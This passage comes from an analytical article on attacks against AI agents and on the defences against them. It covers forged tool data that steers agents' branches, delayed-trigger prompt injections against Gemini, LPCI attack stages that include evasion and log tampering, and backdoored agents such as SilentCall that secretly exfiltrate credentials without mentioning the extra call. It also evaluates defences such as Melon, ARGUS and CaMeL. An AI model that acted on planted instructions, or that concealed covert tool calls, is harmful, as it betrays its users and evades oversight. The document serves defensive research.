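Some failures remain even when the rules work as written. In a banking test by Yu and colleagues, a rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the account number appears only in that file, the code blocks a payment that the user wants. In 8 of 288 attack tests, the agent diverted the attacker's payment to an account the user had paid before. The code allowed these payments because it can check whether an account is familiar, but not whether the user wants to pay it now.

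Uchibeke's results have a similar gap. More than 99% of the payment requests at the restricted levels went to permitted recipients, although they came from people trying to cheat the agent. He did not judge whether those payments were legitimate. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), he also says that his check does not defend against authorized actions that have unintended side effects.

For the refund agent from the first section, the conditions might divide as follows.

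| Condition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The lamp cost less than $100 | The order database |
| The customer has not already received a refund | The payments database |
| The customer chose a refund over a replacement | The conversation |
| The lamp arrived damaged | A photograph and someone's judgement |

Code can verify the price and the earlier refunds, but a guard that sees only the tool call has no record of the customer's choice. *PolicyGuard* (2026) covers such cases, including whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer explicitly confirmed a booking. It uses a second language model to read the whole conversation before each call that changes data. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this design, the simulations took 74% longer on average. *PolicyGuard* assumes an honest user, but a dishonest one could also try to fool the second model with a forged record or a redefinition.

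The shop can't look up in a database whether the lamp is damaged. It can define damage more precisely, for example as a crack or a missing part, but somebody still has to apply the definition to a photograph, which leaves room for persuasion. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built CRAFT, a system that plays a customer seeking refunds or cancellations that the policy forbids. It plans its arguments around the policy, and it worked better than generic methods such as emotional manipulation. The simple defences they tried gave some protection, but not enough.

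Freysa's third round depended entirely on such a judgement. To win, a player had to evoke the feeling of love in the agent within five messages and get it to say "I love you". Code could search for the phrase, but it couldn't determine whether the player had evoked that feeling.

Two executives quoted by PYMNTS recommend that a person approve risky transactions. For the refund agent, this means passing doubtful claims to staff. But a staff member who sees only the customer's photograph has no better evidence than the agent had, so the shop may need to ask for the lamp back before it pays.

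## False facts in tool results and the AgentPI benchmark

An attacker can also mislead an agent without interacting with it directly, as the restaurant owner did with his false rating. An attacker could also put a false statement in the description of a bank payment, where the sender can often write anything. Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI benchmark to test how agents handle such text and whether existing defences against prompt injection help.

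### A transfer that looks like obedience

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user tells a banking agent to transfer money only if the account balance exceeds $5,000. The agent looks up the account, and the tool returns a record with a balance field of 100.0. An attacker has planted a false statement that contradicts this balance in the record's free-text description. If the agent relies on the description, it treats the condition as met and makes the transfer. Wang and colleagues call this attack branch divergence.

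Suppose a guard inspects the transfer just before it runs. The user mentioned a transfer, so the tool is acceptable. The amount and the recipient match the request, and the agent checked the account first, as the user wanted. An agent that had correctly read a balance of $6,000 would have made the same call.

Let A(q) be the set of actions that the request q allows under some condition. Here those actions are transferring the money and leaving it alone. An action check tests whether the proposed action is in A(q), and the transfer passes whatever the balance is. A premise check tests whether c(x), the condition for choosing that action, is true. The guard needs a premise check to find the fault, so it has to reread the record and compare the balance with $5,000.

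The record still contains the true balance, so the agent had the evidence it needed. In the notation used earlier, c(o) is 0, and the model got 1 through faulty reasoning. If the attacker could change the balance field, c(o) would also be 1, and rereading the record would not reveal the error.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent if the agent's next action depends on something it observes during the task. "Pay the plumber's invoice" is context-dependent because the amount and account number are in the invoice, whereas "send $500 to this account" already specifies both. Many defences treat everything that doesn't come from the user as untrusted, which hardly affects the $500 transfer but prevents the agent from paying the invoice.

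None of the five earlier benchmarks reviewed had attacks written to fit context-dependent tasks, so a defence could score well by suppressing information that a real task would need. AgentPI has five types of context-dependent task, each with its own attack.

| Attack | What the user asks for | What the attacker plants |
|---|---|---|
| Action switching | Check a refund and transfer that amount to savings | A command to pay a bill instead |
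| Parameter manipulation | Pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner | A "correction" that changes the total |
| Branch divergence | Transfer money only if the balance exceeds $5,000 | A false statement that contradicts the balance |
| Reasoning corruption | Send a rebate to the client who made the largest single payment | A claim that the data is corrupt and that another client paid the most |
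| Delegation exploitation | Read a cancellation code from a payment record and use it | A fake system error that proposes a transfer |

Action switching is ordinary prompt injection. Delegation exploitation is harder to judge because the user told the agent to act on what it found in that field, and it is unclear how far that permission extends. In parameter manipulation, the agent chooses the right tool but fills in a wrong value, much as Codex did when it deleted the wrong folder.

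Reasoning corruption targets a calculation over several records, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list. Suppose Aster paid $900, Birch paid $2,400 and Cedar paid $150, and an attacker plants a note saying that these figures are corrupt and that Cedar paid the most. An agent that believes the note sends the rebate to Cedar. It has evaluated the condition "this client made the largest payment" incorrectly for two clients, with a false positive for Cedar and a false negative for Birch. An auditor would have to compare all the payments to notice the error, whereas the branch divergence example requires checking only one number.

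The planted statement may not have to be false. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack that adds a single truthful sentence to the evidence. An attacking model maps how the evidence supports the correct answer, then picks one link and writes a sentence aimed at it. The attack is scored only on questions that the victim answers correctly without the sentence. In the rebate example, a remark that Cedar made more payments than anyone else would pass a fact-check but might lead a careless agent to confuse the number of payments with their size.

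Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual account of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes data for an instruction, is incomplete. In several of their attacks, the agent still treats the data as data, but it accepts an untrusted claim as a trusted value.

### What the defences stopped

AgentPI has 200 samples, ten for each of the five attacks in each of four settings: banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The cost table lists eight defences, although the count is nine in part of the text.

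Four of the eight change the text the model reads. They put markers around untrusted data, paraphrase it, repeat the user's request after it, or add a warning to the prompt. The other four work on the agent's actions.

- Tool Filter allows only the tools that the request seems to need.
- Task Shield asks whether each action serves the user's task.
- Melon runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the call probably came from the data.
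- Progent enforces a policy on which tools the agent may use and how.

The researchers measured the attack success rate, the utility (the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it), and the time and tokens used.

Progent and Melon reduced the success of action switching and delegation exploitation to nearly zero. But Wang and colleagues report that neither was significantly better than no defence against parameter manipulation, branch divergence and reasoning corruption. Melon may miss these attacks because its masked run hides the user's rule. Without that rule, a false statement about a balance gives the agent no reason to transfer money, so the masked run contains no transfer and the comparison doesn't detect the attack.

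Progent's utility fell below 0.3. A defence can stop attacks by refusing to act, so Progent's good results against action switching are less impressive than they seem. It also took only 79% as long as an undefended agent, which the researchers attribute to early refusals. Task Shield took about three times as long as no defence, and Melon nearly twice as long. The four text defences added little overhead and preserved most of the utility, but they gave almost no protection.

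The problem extends beyond these eight defences. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not support context-dependent tasks unaided, including several that isolate the planner from untrusted data. Five of the 34 can support such tasks with a person's help. Task Shield, Melon and Progent are among the seven judged able to support these tasks unaided, so the experiment included some of the designs that should have coped best.

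However, each attack has only 40 samples, so an observed success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 65%. The paper shows most of its results in charts. For branch divergence and reasoning corruption, the text gives only one pair of figures, under 50% against a baseline above 70%, and doesn't name the defence. If these are attack success rates, at least one defence helped noticeably, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the defences made no significant difference.

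### A defence that checks the premise

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) say in *ARGUS* that other researchers could not rerun AgentPI because nobody had released it. They built a larger benchmark, AgentLure, with 320 samples and eight attacks. One attack, condition injection, gets the agent to accept a fabricated condition and take the wrong branch. The team also used GPT-4o-mini.

Their results for Melon differ sharply from AgentPI's. Melon reduced the overall attack success rate from 28.8% to 1.6%, and no single attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. However, when there was no attack, the agent using Melon completed only 65% of the tasks, compared with 92.5% for the undefended agent. The kind of attack may explain part of the difference from AgentPI. Weng, Feng and colleagues describe their payloads as instructions written to fit the surrounding text, such as a note on an electricity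 bill asking for a service charge to be sent to another account. Melon is designed to detect instructions, and a bare false fact contains little for it to detect.

Their own defence, ARGUS, checks the premise. It records which observations led to each proposed action and separates the passages in each observation that earlier evidence supports from those it doesn't. If an action that changes something relies on an unsupported passage, ARGUS checks whether the supported passages alone would justify the action. It also checks that the action stays within the user's task. In the electricity example, the bill can justify paying the electricity company, but nothing the agent has read supports the service charge, so ARGUS blocks that payment.

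With ARGUS, the attack success rate was 3.8% and the agent completed 87.5% of unattacked tasks. When the researchers removed the step that divides observations into passages, condition injection succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with at most 7.5% for the complete system. This suggests that much of the protection comes from separating good evidence from bad within the same document. Attackers who knew the whole design and could study its earlier decisions raised the overall rate only to 5.9%. But the checks in ARGUS are language model calls, so they can also misjudge a passage.

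### False results and newer models

Results for GPT-4o-mini are weak evidence about the agents people use now, but several 2026 studies tested newer models on related tasks. The broadest, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), gave 14 models altered results from three tools, without planting any instructions in them. In the search tests, it replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as the name of a former German chancellor when the question asked for the current one.

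On average, the models adopted the wrong answer in 68.0% of the search tests. Adopting a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show bad judgement, because people give agents search tools so that they can learn things they don't know. But even on questions the models could answer correctly without searching, they adopted the wrong answer 56.4% of the time on average. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did better on a smaller set of questions. They adopted about half of the wrong answers overall, and between 33.3% and 40.0% on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

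The models varied far more when the false result came from a tool that runs code. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of plausible wrong results in arithmetic problems, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%, even though both could solve about 93% of the problems without the tool. When tasks required a model to look up a fact and then calculate with it, corrupting both results reduced average accuracy from over 98% to between 19.8% and 26.2%.

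Some models noticed a problem with the tool result. They made extra tool calls, questioned the result in their reasoning and sometimes wrote down the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. Prompting the models to verify results reduced adoption of false results for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

These tests measured agents' answers rather than which branch they took. An agent that accepts a wrong number in an answer will probably also accept it in a condition. The misfire rate should still be lower than the adoption rate, because many wrong numbers fall on the same side of the threshold as the right one. For example, if the true balance is $100, a false balance of $300 still fails the $5,000 test, although an attacker would choose a number that passes.

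*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tested four open-source agents and two commercial services that answer questions about databases. The commercial services resisted many attempts to hijack them but remained vulnerable to misleading evidence. Replacing the underlying model changed which attacks worked but did not remove the risk.

### Should an agent trust the field over the text?

The particular rule in the $5,000 example would work if the agent relied on the balance field and ignored the description. The bank's software calculates the balance, while an outsider may be able to write the description. The harness could even read the field and make the comparison in code, so that the model never has to decide.

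Trusting fields over free text is less convincing as a general policy, because free text is sometimes right when a field is wrong. A stock database may list twelve lamps that were destroyed in a flood, according to a note from the warehouse. *Data Agents Under Attack* recommends resolving such conflicts by explicit provenance, a record of where each piece of evidence came from, rather than by preferring one kind of data. On that view, the agent should believe the balance field because the bank wrote it, and the note if it really came from the warehouse.

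A model may also mistake free text for a field. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted free text that imitated the structure around it. An ordinary parser treats the imitation as part of a comment or an email, but a language model may read it as a separate record with its own trusted fields, even if the imitation is inexact. Across six models, the attack worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON, a common format for tool results. So an agent told to trust the balance field could still believe a forged balance field inside the description.

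In one demonstration, a user asks a browser agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. One review contains a fake "Read More" button, labelled with the identifier that the agent's software has assigned to the real "Buy Now" button. The agent clicks what it takes to be "Read More" and buys the product. In another demonstration, an attacker's comment on a software project appears to come from a maintainer, and a coding agent told to apply only the maintainer's fix runs the attacker's command.

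Choi and colleagues confirmed such attacks on Claude in Chrome, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, among others, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged their reports. Some agents asked the user for approval first, but this did not help much because the coding agents explained their actions using the same misreading. A user would see a sensible reason to approve what looked like a maintainer's fix. Defences that limited injected instructions to a success rate of 0.7% or less let through up to 50% of these attacks.

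The browser attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict. The researchers also found that tracking where each value came from can prevent the attacks if the policy is detailed enough. The simplest protection for the bank balance is still to have code extract the field before the model sees the record, since a parser would not mistake the description for the balance.

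Labelling doubtful data may help less than expected. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a record with the wrong colour code for an item and asked for the code, with the option of declining to answer. The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record carried several extra fields, including one that marked it as unchecked. The extra fields did make the model more cautious about correct records, reducing its correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. This is one small, artificial task, and when Bronder repeated the test four days later, the rate for the unlabelled record fell to 7 of 24. Yang and colleagues had somewhat better results with simple labels. Marking search results as low in reliability reduced adoption in every model they tested.

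### When the attacker writes the only evidence

Sometimes the attacker legitimately controls the field, as when a seller fills in the condition of a second-hand lamp or a company writes the account number on its own invoice. Parsing these fields correctly only ensures that the agent reads what the attacker wrote.

ARGUS failed in a case like this. A forged invoice gave the attacker's account number, and the agent had no other evidence of where to send the money. Every step from the invoice to the payment was consistent, so ARGUS released the payment. This is the harder version of the $5,000 example, in which c(o) itself is wrong.

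Wang and colleagues suggest adding a verifier that checks whether the agent's reasoning follows from its observations. Such a verifier could catch the agent that ignored a balance of $100, but it would approve the forged invoice. They also suggest letting untrusted data fill in values but not influence which branch the agent takes. That would stop some attacks, but it would also prevent users from having the agent choose a branch based on what it finds, and it would not catch a false account number.

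Evidence is often unstructured text. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested how agents that search for documents and write reports respond to credible documents that support a false conclusion. Even limited exposure to these documents could lead an agent to adopt the false conclusion in its report. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Filters have trouble with such text because an honest writer, such as a manager who really has approved a payment, may use the same words as a fraudster. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 professional-looking emails, some of which included a clause asserting authority. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Even a detector with a perfect score would only have identified which emails claimed authority, not which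 claims were true.

Weng, Feng and colleagues recommend signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons between records. For an invoice, the agent could compare the account number with the one on the supplier's earlier bills. Bronder's experiment gives some reason to think agents would use an independent source like this. In a separate run, he gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that looked up the correct colour code independently. The model used it in all 144 trials and never gave the wrong code. However, the tool was always right, and the setup encouraged the model to use it. An agent paying a new supplier's first invoice may have no earlier bill to compare it with, and calling a telephone number printed on the invoice would reach whoever wrote it.

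## Planted instructions that wait for a trigger

An attacker can plant an instruction that the agent reads but acts on only after a later event, such as a common reply from the user, a keyword or the start of a new session. A false balance or a forged invoice instead affects a decision that the agent is already about to make. MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives evading detection and getting past controls as reasons for the delay. Some agents refuse to use certain tools during a conversation turn in which they have read untrusted text, but a delayed instruction takes effect after that turn.

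### False memories in Gemini

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found this gap in Google's Gemini assistant, then called Bard, in November 2023. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes a test in which planted text got the assistant to call its flight and hotel tools, but not the Workspace tool, which can open the user's emails and documents. Google had blocked that tool, but only for the turn in which the untrusted text arrived. Rehberger then wrote a test email that told Gemini to carry out a task when the user made their next request. Gemini read the email on one turn and, on the next, opened a document in his drive and displayed its contents.

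In February 2025, Rehberger published a demonstration that used the same delay to alter Gemini's long-term memory, which holds facts about a paying subscriber for use in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document about Albert Einstein with a hidden instruction at the start. When Rehberger uploaded it and asked for a summary, Gemini wrote an ordinary one, then added the attacker's condition and a question about whether he wanted to learn more. The condition listed several common replies, including "yes" and "no", so almost any answer would satisfy it. He answered yes, and Gemini saved to its memory that he was 102 and that he believed the earth was flat. The false age was still there when he asked Gemini how old he was.

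Gemini correctly detected that the attacker's condition was met, because the user had said yes. It got a different condition wrong, whether the user had asked it to save a memory, since he had agreed only to hear more about Einstein.

Let uₜ be 1 if untrusted text arrives on turn t, and 0 otherwise. A guard that blocks sensitive tools only when uₜ = 1 allows the call on turn 2, because the document arrived on turn 1. A guard that blocks them whenever max(u₁, …, uₜ) = 1 keeps them blocked for the rest of the conversation once untrusted text arrives. Rehberger recommends a softer version, in which the user has to confirm every sensitive tool call after untrusted text has entered the chat. But a user who reads one email early in a long conversation must then approve every later sensitive call, including those they asked for themselves, and may stop reading the confirmation prompts.

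Google had known about the delay technique for over a year when Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024. According to Techzine, Google had restricted how Gemini displays links, which closed the known route for stealing data, but had done nothing more about delayed tool use itself. It rated the memory attack low in both likelihood and impact but did not rule out a fix. That rating has some basis, because the victim has to upload a malicious document and keep talking, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant, because false information in memory can influence later conversations.

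### Calendar invitations and the word "thanks"

An attacker who can send text directly to a place the assistant reads doesn't need the victim to upload anything. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the invitation's title entered the conversation. Gemini listed the events, and the user's thanks triggered the planted action.

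In different tests, Gemini opened the windows in the user's home, turned on the boiler, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and opened a web address that revealed the user's approximate location. Another pair of invitations made Gemini send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attack that deleted a calendar event used an even broader trigger, which almost any English word of three or more letters would satisfy.

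The delay also got around a barrier between Gemini's components. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and starts specialised agents for the calendar, the home devices and the phone's other apps. The calendar agent can't start the home agent, and its context stays private, but it passes its output to the orchestrator, and that output included the planted title. On the next turn, the orchestrator used its own permission to start the home agent.

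Nassi and colleagues describe 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They worked on the live products with their own accounts and recorded videos, which is good evidence that the attacks were possible. The count of 14 is generous, because the false-memory scenario relies on Rehberger's demonstration, and they present phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of the other attacks. The researchers rated ten scenarios as high risk or worse. Their likelihood scores reflect factors such as the attacker's skill and equipment, so they don't measure how often an attempt succeeds. The victim's calendar must also accept the invitation, which depends on its settings, although one from a spouse or colleague would usually be accepted.

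Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that the instruction outlasts the conversation because it is stored in a calendar entry. A question about the week's events in a new conversation could therefore make the agent read it again.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It gave this report high priority, unlike Rehberger's. In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but said it had deployed several defences and rerun the original attacks with many variations. The defences included confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and a classifier for malicious instructions. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the original delay technique then failed in every attempt, but a variant still worked until Google improved the classifier.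 Google confirmed that fix on 14 November 2025.

### Events that start an agent

An attacker can sometimes use a trigger that the agent's owner has already set up instead of inventing one. For example, the refund agent in the first section starts whenever an email arrives with "damaged" in its subject line, so anyone who discovers this can start it by sending such an email.

Another ATLAS entry, MITRE's *Activation Triggers*, describes how attackers may look for the keywords, incoming emails, new documents, messages or other workflows that activate an agent. Attackers who find these triggers learn how the owner controls the agent and may be able to start it from outside. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent entries, lists activation triggers among the things an attacker would want to find out, along with the agent's tools and data sources.

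A related entry, MITRE's *Triggered*, describes prompt injections that a user action or another event sets off. The attacker may have placed the malicious text in the victim's environment earlier, through a public-facing application. In the shop example, a customer might leave malicious instructions in an order note and later send an email about damage. The email would contain nothing suspicious, so a filter that scanned only incoming emails would pass it. The agent would then open the order, as its job requires, and read the note.

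A start condition such as "run when an email arrives" lets strangers decide when the agent runs. Restricting it to emails from customers with a recent order would make the agent harder to start from outside, though a real customer could still start it.

### The evidence for LPCI

*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) proposes the term LPCI for attacks that store hidden, conditional instructions in an agent's memory, document database or tool results. The paper divides an attack into six stages.

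1. In reconnaissance, the attacker studies how the system arranges its prompts and roles.
2. Logic-layer injection introduces text meant to override the system's rules.
3. Trigger execution runs the planted logic, either at once or when a condition is met.
4. Persistence or reuse keeps the text active across prompts or sessions.
5. Evasion disguises the text, for example by encoding it.
6. Trace tampering alters the logs to hinder an investigation.

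The order is a little confusing because text has to persist before a delayed trigger can fire. The paper also gives a simpler sequence of injection, storage, trigger and execution, which fits the Gemini cases better.

The researchers finished testing five models in June 2025. Their attacks included encoded instructions, delayed triggers, changed roles, poisoned documents and fake tools. A "warning" in their results means an ambiguous or partly safe response.

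| Model | Tests | Blocked | Warning | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 2 | 26 | 68 (70.8%) |
| Claude | 400 | 83 | 191 | 126 (31.5%) |
| LLaMA3 | 400 | 2 | 202 | 196 (49.0%) |
| ChatGPT | 405 | 344 | 0 | 61 (15.1%) |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 400 | 16 | 189 | 195 (48.8%) |

The paper gives the total as 1,700 cases, but the rows add up to 1,701. That error is harmless, but others affect the findings. The abstract reports execution rates of "up to 49%", although Gemini's was 70.8%. The text gives Gemini's block rate as 0.5%, which is LLaMA3's figure. The overall failure rate of 43% matches the simple average of the five percentages, which gives Gemini's 96 tests as much weight as ChatGPT's 405. Dividing the 646 executed cases by the total number of tests gives 38%. The pass rates count warnings as passes for Gemini, Claude and LLaMA3 but not for Mixtral, so Mixtral appears to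 pass 4% of its tests and LLaMA3 51%, though their results are almost the same.

The results combine all the types of attack, which is a more serious problem here because they don't show how often a delayed trigger worked or whether delaying an instruction made it more likely to succeed. The number of executed prompts also equals the number that exposed a vulnerability for every model, although the paper defines these differently.

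Atta and colleagues also propose a set of defences, part of a framework that the lead author's consulting firm is developing. They report that the framework blocked 84.94% of the attacks, exactly the same rate as ChatGPT without it. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed to tell. A later summary, *Logic-Layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Huang, Atta and Mehmood, 2026), repeats the stages and defences without adding figures.

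The paper is therefore more useful for its description of the attack than for its success rates. It also reports a few separate demonstrations, including one on the chatbot platform Poe in which an instruction planted in one session triggered an invoice approval in another. But the Gemini studies are stronger evidence that delayed instructions work, because they show each step from the planted text to the action.

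### Backdoors trained into a model

A backdoor is a condition that an attacker trains into the model, unlike the planted conditions above, which are text that somebody could find and delete. *Kerkoporta* (2026) defines a backdoor by three parts: a trigger added to the input, a payload that changes the desired output into the attacker's, and a poison rate, the fraction of training examples that contain both. After training, the model behaves normally unless the trigger appears.

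In a 2026 experiment called SilentCall, Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to behave correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, an agent made the tool call the user wanted but added a second call that sent out credentials, such as passwords or access keys. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that this happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and that the agent never mentioned the second call in its visible reply. Standard alignment benchmarks did not detect the backdoor.

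A backdoor can survive further training. In BadAgent, a 2024 experiment, the trigger could be in the user's request or in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time and never activated on clean inputs. Further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%. The attackers used at most 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the task's training data in the main experiments, so the results don't show that a tiny fraction of a large training set would be enough to plant a backdoor.

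Poisoning an agent's memory can have a similar effect without changing the model. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a 2024 attack that poisoned only 0.1% of a memory or knowledge base. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and reduced normal performance by less than 1%. *AGENTQ* (2026) also treats poisoned memory separately from poisoned training data. The difference matters most during cleanup, because poisoned memory entries can be deleted once somebody finds them, while a backdoored model has no such entries and may have to be replaced.

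Developers often train agents on recordings of earlier agents at work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an attacker can plant instructions in the environments where developers make these recordings. If an agent follows them, its recording becomes a bad example, and training on it can build the behaviour into the next model.

### Why short tests miss dormant conditions

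*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025), which shares authors with the LPCI paper, defines the trigger as a function τ(M, E, T) of the agent's memory M, its environment E and the time T. The function returns 1 if the planted instruction should run and 0 if not. A test can expose the instruction only if it creates a combination of memory, environment and time for which τ is 1.

Repeating a test helps when an agent fails at random, but not when the test holds the relevant variable fixed. If a backdoor activates in 2028, tests with the clock set to 2026 will all give τ = 0, however many are run. Similarly, a test that ends when Gemini delivers its summary never includes the user's reply. Google's original guard would pass that test every time because it blocked the tool on the turn being tested.

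What the test has to change depends on the kind of trigger.

| Trigger | What the test must change |
|---|---|
| A common reply | Continue for at least one turn after the agent reads the text |
| A new session | End the conversation and start another without clearing the memory |
| A date | Run the same task with the clock set to different times |
| An outside event | Simulate the email, message or new document that starts the agent |
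| An unknown keyword | Vary the wording of requests and documents |

The table starts with the trigger that is easiest to test, a common event such as a word of thanks. An attacker who wants an instruction to run reliably will choose this kind of trigger. To test for it, the tester should plant a harmless instruction, such as one to add a label to a file, and see whether it runs when the event occurs. A rare keyword is much harder to find because the tester can't try every word. It is also less convenient for an outside attacker, unless he can supply the keyword himself, for example by sending an email that contains it.

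Tests that change one variable at a time may still miss the trigger. If an instruction needs both a new session and a particular date, starting a new session on any other date won't activate it, and neither will changing the date within the original session. A test suite that resets the memory before every task will also miss text that an earlier task planted there, because the reset deletes it.

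The test also has to record the agent's actions. SilentCall's extra tool call did not appear in the reply, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes another attack in which the agent uses an untrusted service but still gives the correct answer. A test that checks only the final answer would miss both attacks. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) therefore measures three rates: how often a clean agent completes its tasks, how often a triggered agent does what the attacker wants, and how often it also completes the user's task in those triggered runs. If the last two are both high, the user may have no reason to suspect an attack.

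Some checks work without anyone knowing the trigger in advance. Nassi and colleagues suggest running a session twice, once with the outside data and once without it, and asking the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. For example, when a user says thanks, only the run that includes the malicious invitation would open a window. The comparison has to happen when the trigger fires, because the two runs may look the same before then. It would also flag many legitimate actions that depend on outside data, such as paying an invoice.

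This comparison doesn't work for a trained backdoor, because both runs use the same model. A tester can instead give the agent the same request on two different dates and compare the tool calls, since a request to rename a file should lead to the same calls in any year. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Pallakonda and colleagues report three other ways to catch SilentCall: monitoring tool calls as they happen, sampling the model's outputs with more randomness than usual, and examining the distribution of its weights. Monitoring can catch the extra call whatever date the attacker chose, but only once the agent attempts it, so the monitor must be able to block the call before it sends the credentials.

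## Branch steering against plans written in advance

In the Gemini attacks, planted text reached a model that could still choose which tool to call next. Planning before the agent reads any outside data prevents this but leaves the agent open to branch steering.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, carries data between them.

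Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1 and store the result as $VAR2, and then display $VAR2. The privileged model handles only these names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it.

Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller may pass on the quarantined model's output if the model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and code confirms that the output is one of them. A bare "yes" or "no" can't contain an instruction, but it can still be the wrong answer, which is what branch steering relies on.

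Google DeepMind later developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. Its planner turns the whole request into a short program, which an interpreter runs. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind team found in Willison's original design. In the example, a user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step that deletes files, but can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore adds rules about where each value may go. These rules serve data-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot choose the branch or set an action's critical values.

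### What control-flow integrity guarantees

Control-flow integrity means that an agent performs only the actions in its authorised plan. In a Dual-LLM system, the planner determines which functions can run, in what order and under what conditions, and nothing the agent reads later can change that.

A plan with conditions contains several possible paths. Let P be the set of all of them, and let π(o) be the path the interpreter follows when the agent's observations are o. Control-flow integrity means that

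π(o) ∈ P for every o,

including any o that an attacker can produce. In branch steering, the attacker replaces o with a false o′ for which π(o′) ≠ π(o). The new path is also in P, so the attack succeeds without breaking the guarantee. If the refund agent's plan contains only a payment and a handover, for example, no customer can make it email out the customer list, but a photograph of somebody else's broken lamp can still make it pay.

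The guarantee is weaker for agents that operate a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, whereas a function such as send_email always sends an email. A plan may contain the step "click where the quarantined model found the button". If an attacker controls the coordinates, that authorised step can open a website, submit a form or delete a file.

### Planning for an unseen screen

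*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to computer-use agents. These agents normally look at a new screenshot before every step, but a planner isolated from the screen cannot. The paper's solution is single-shot planning, in which the planner writes one program from the user's request alone, covering every screen state it predicts the agent will encounter. While the program runs, a quarantined model that can read images answers questions about the screen.

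These plans must branch because the planner has little information about the starting point. One test task is to browse "the natural products database", and it begins on the website drugs.com, which the request doesn't mention. GPT-5's plan first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty browser page, with a branch for each. It then deals with any cookie notice, trying four descriptions of the accept button. Next it tries the website's own search box, and falls back on a general web search if the results look irrelevant. Gemini 3 Pro's plan for the same task, which the researchers judged insufficient, had fewer branches and was quick to leave the site for databases the model had learned about in training.

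They instructed the planner to organise its programs around a cycle of three steps.

1. **Observe.** The quarantined model describes the screenshot, or a tool returns the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** A function called verify_hypothesis has a model compare this description with a state the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch.
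3. **Act.** The quarantined model locates the right button or field, and the interpreter clicks or types.

The second step compares two pieces of text without looking at the screen again, so if the description is false, the verdict will probably be false too. In the notation used earlier, the step helps make ĉ(o) equal c(o), but it can't reveal that o misrepresents the world.

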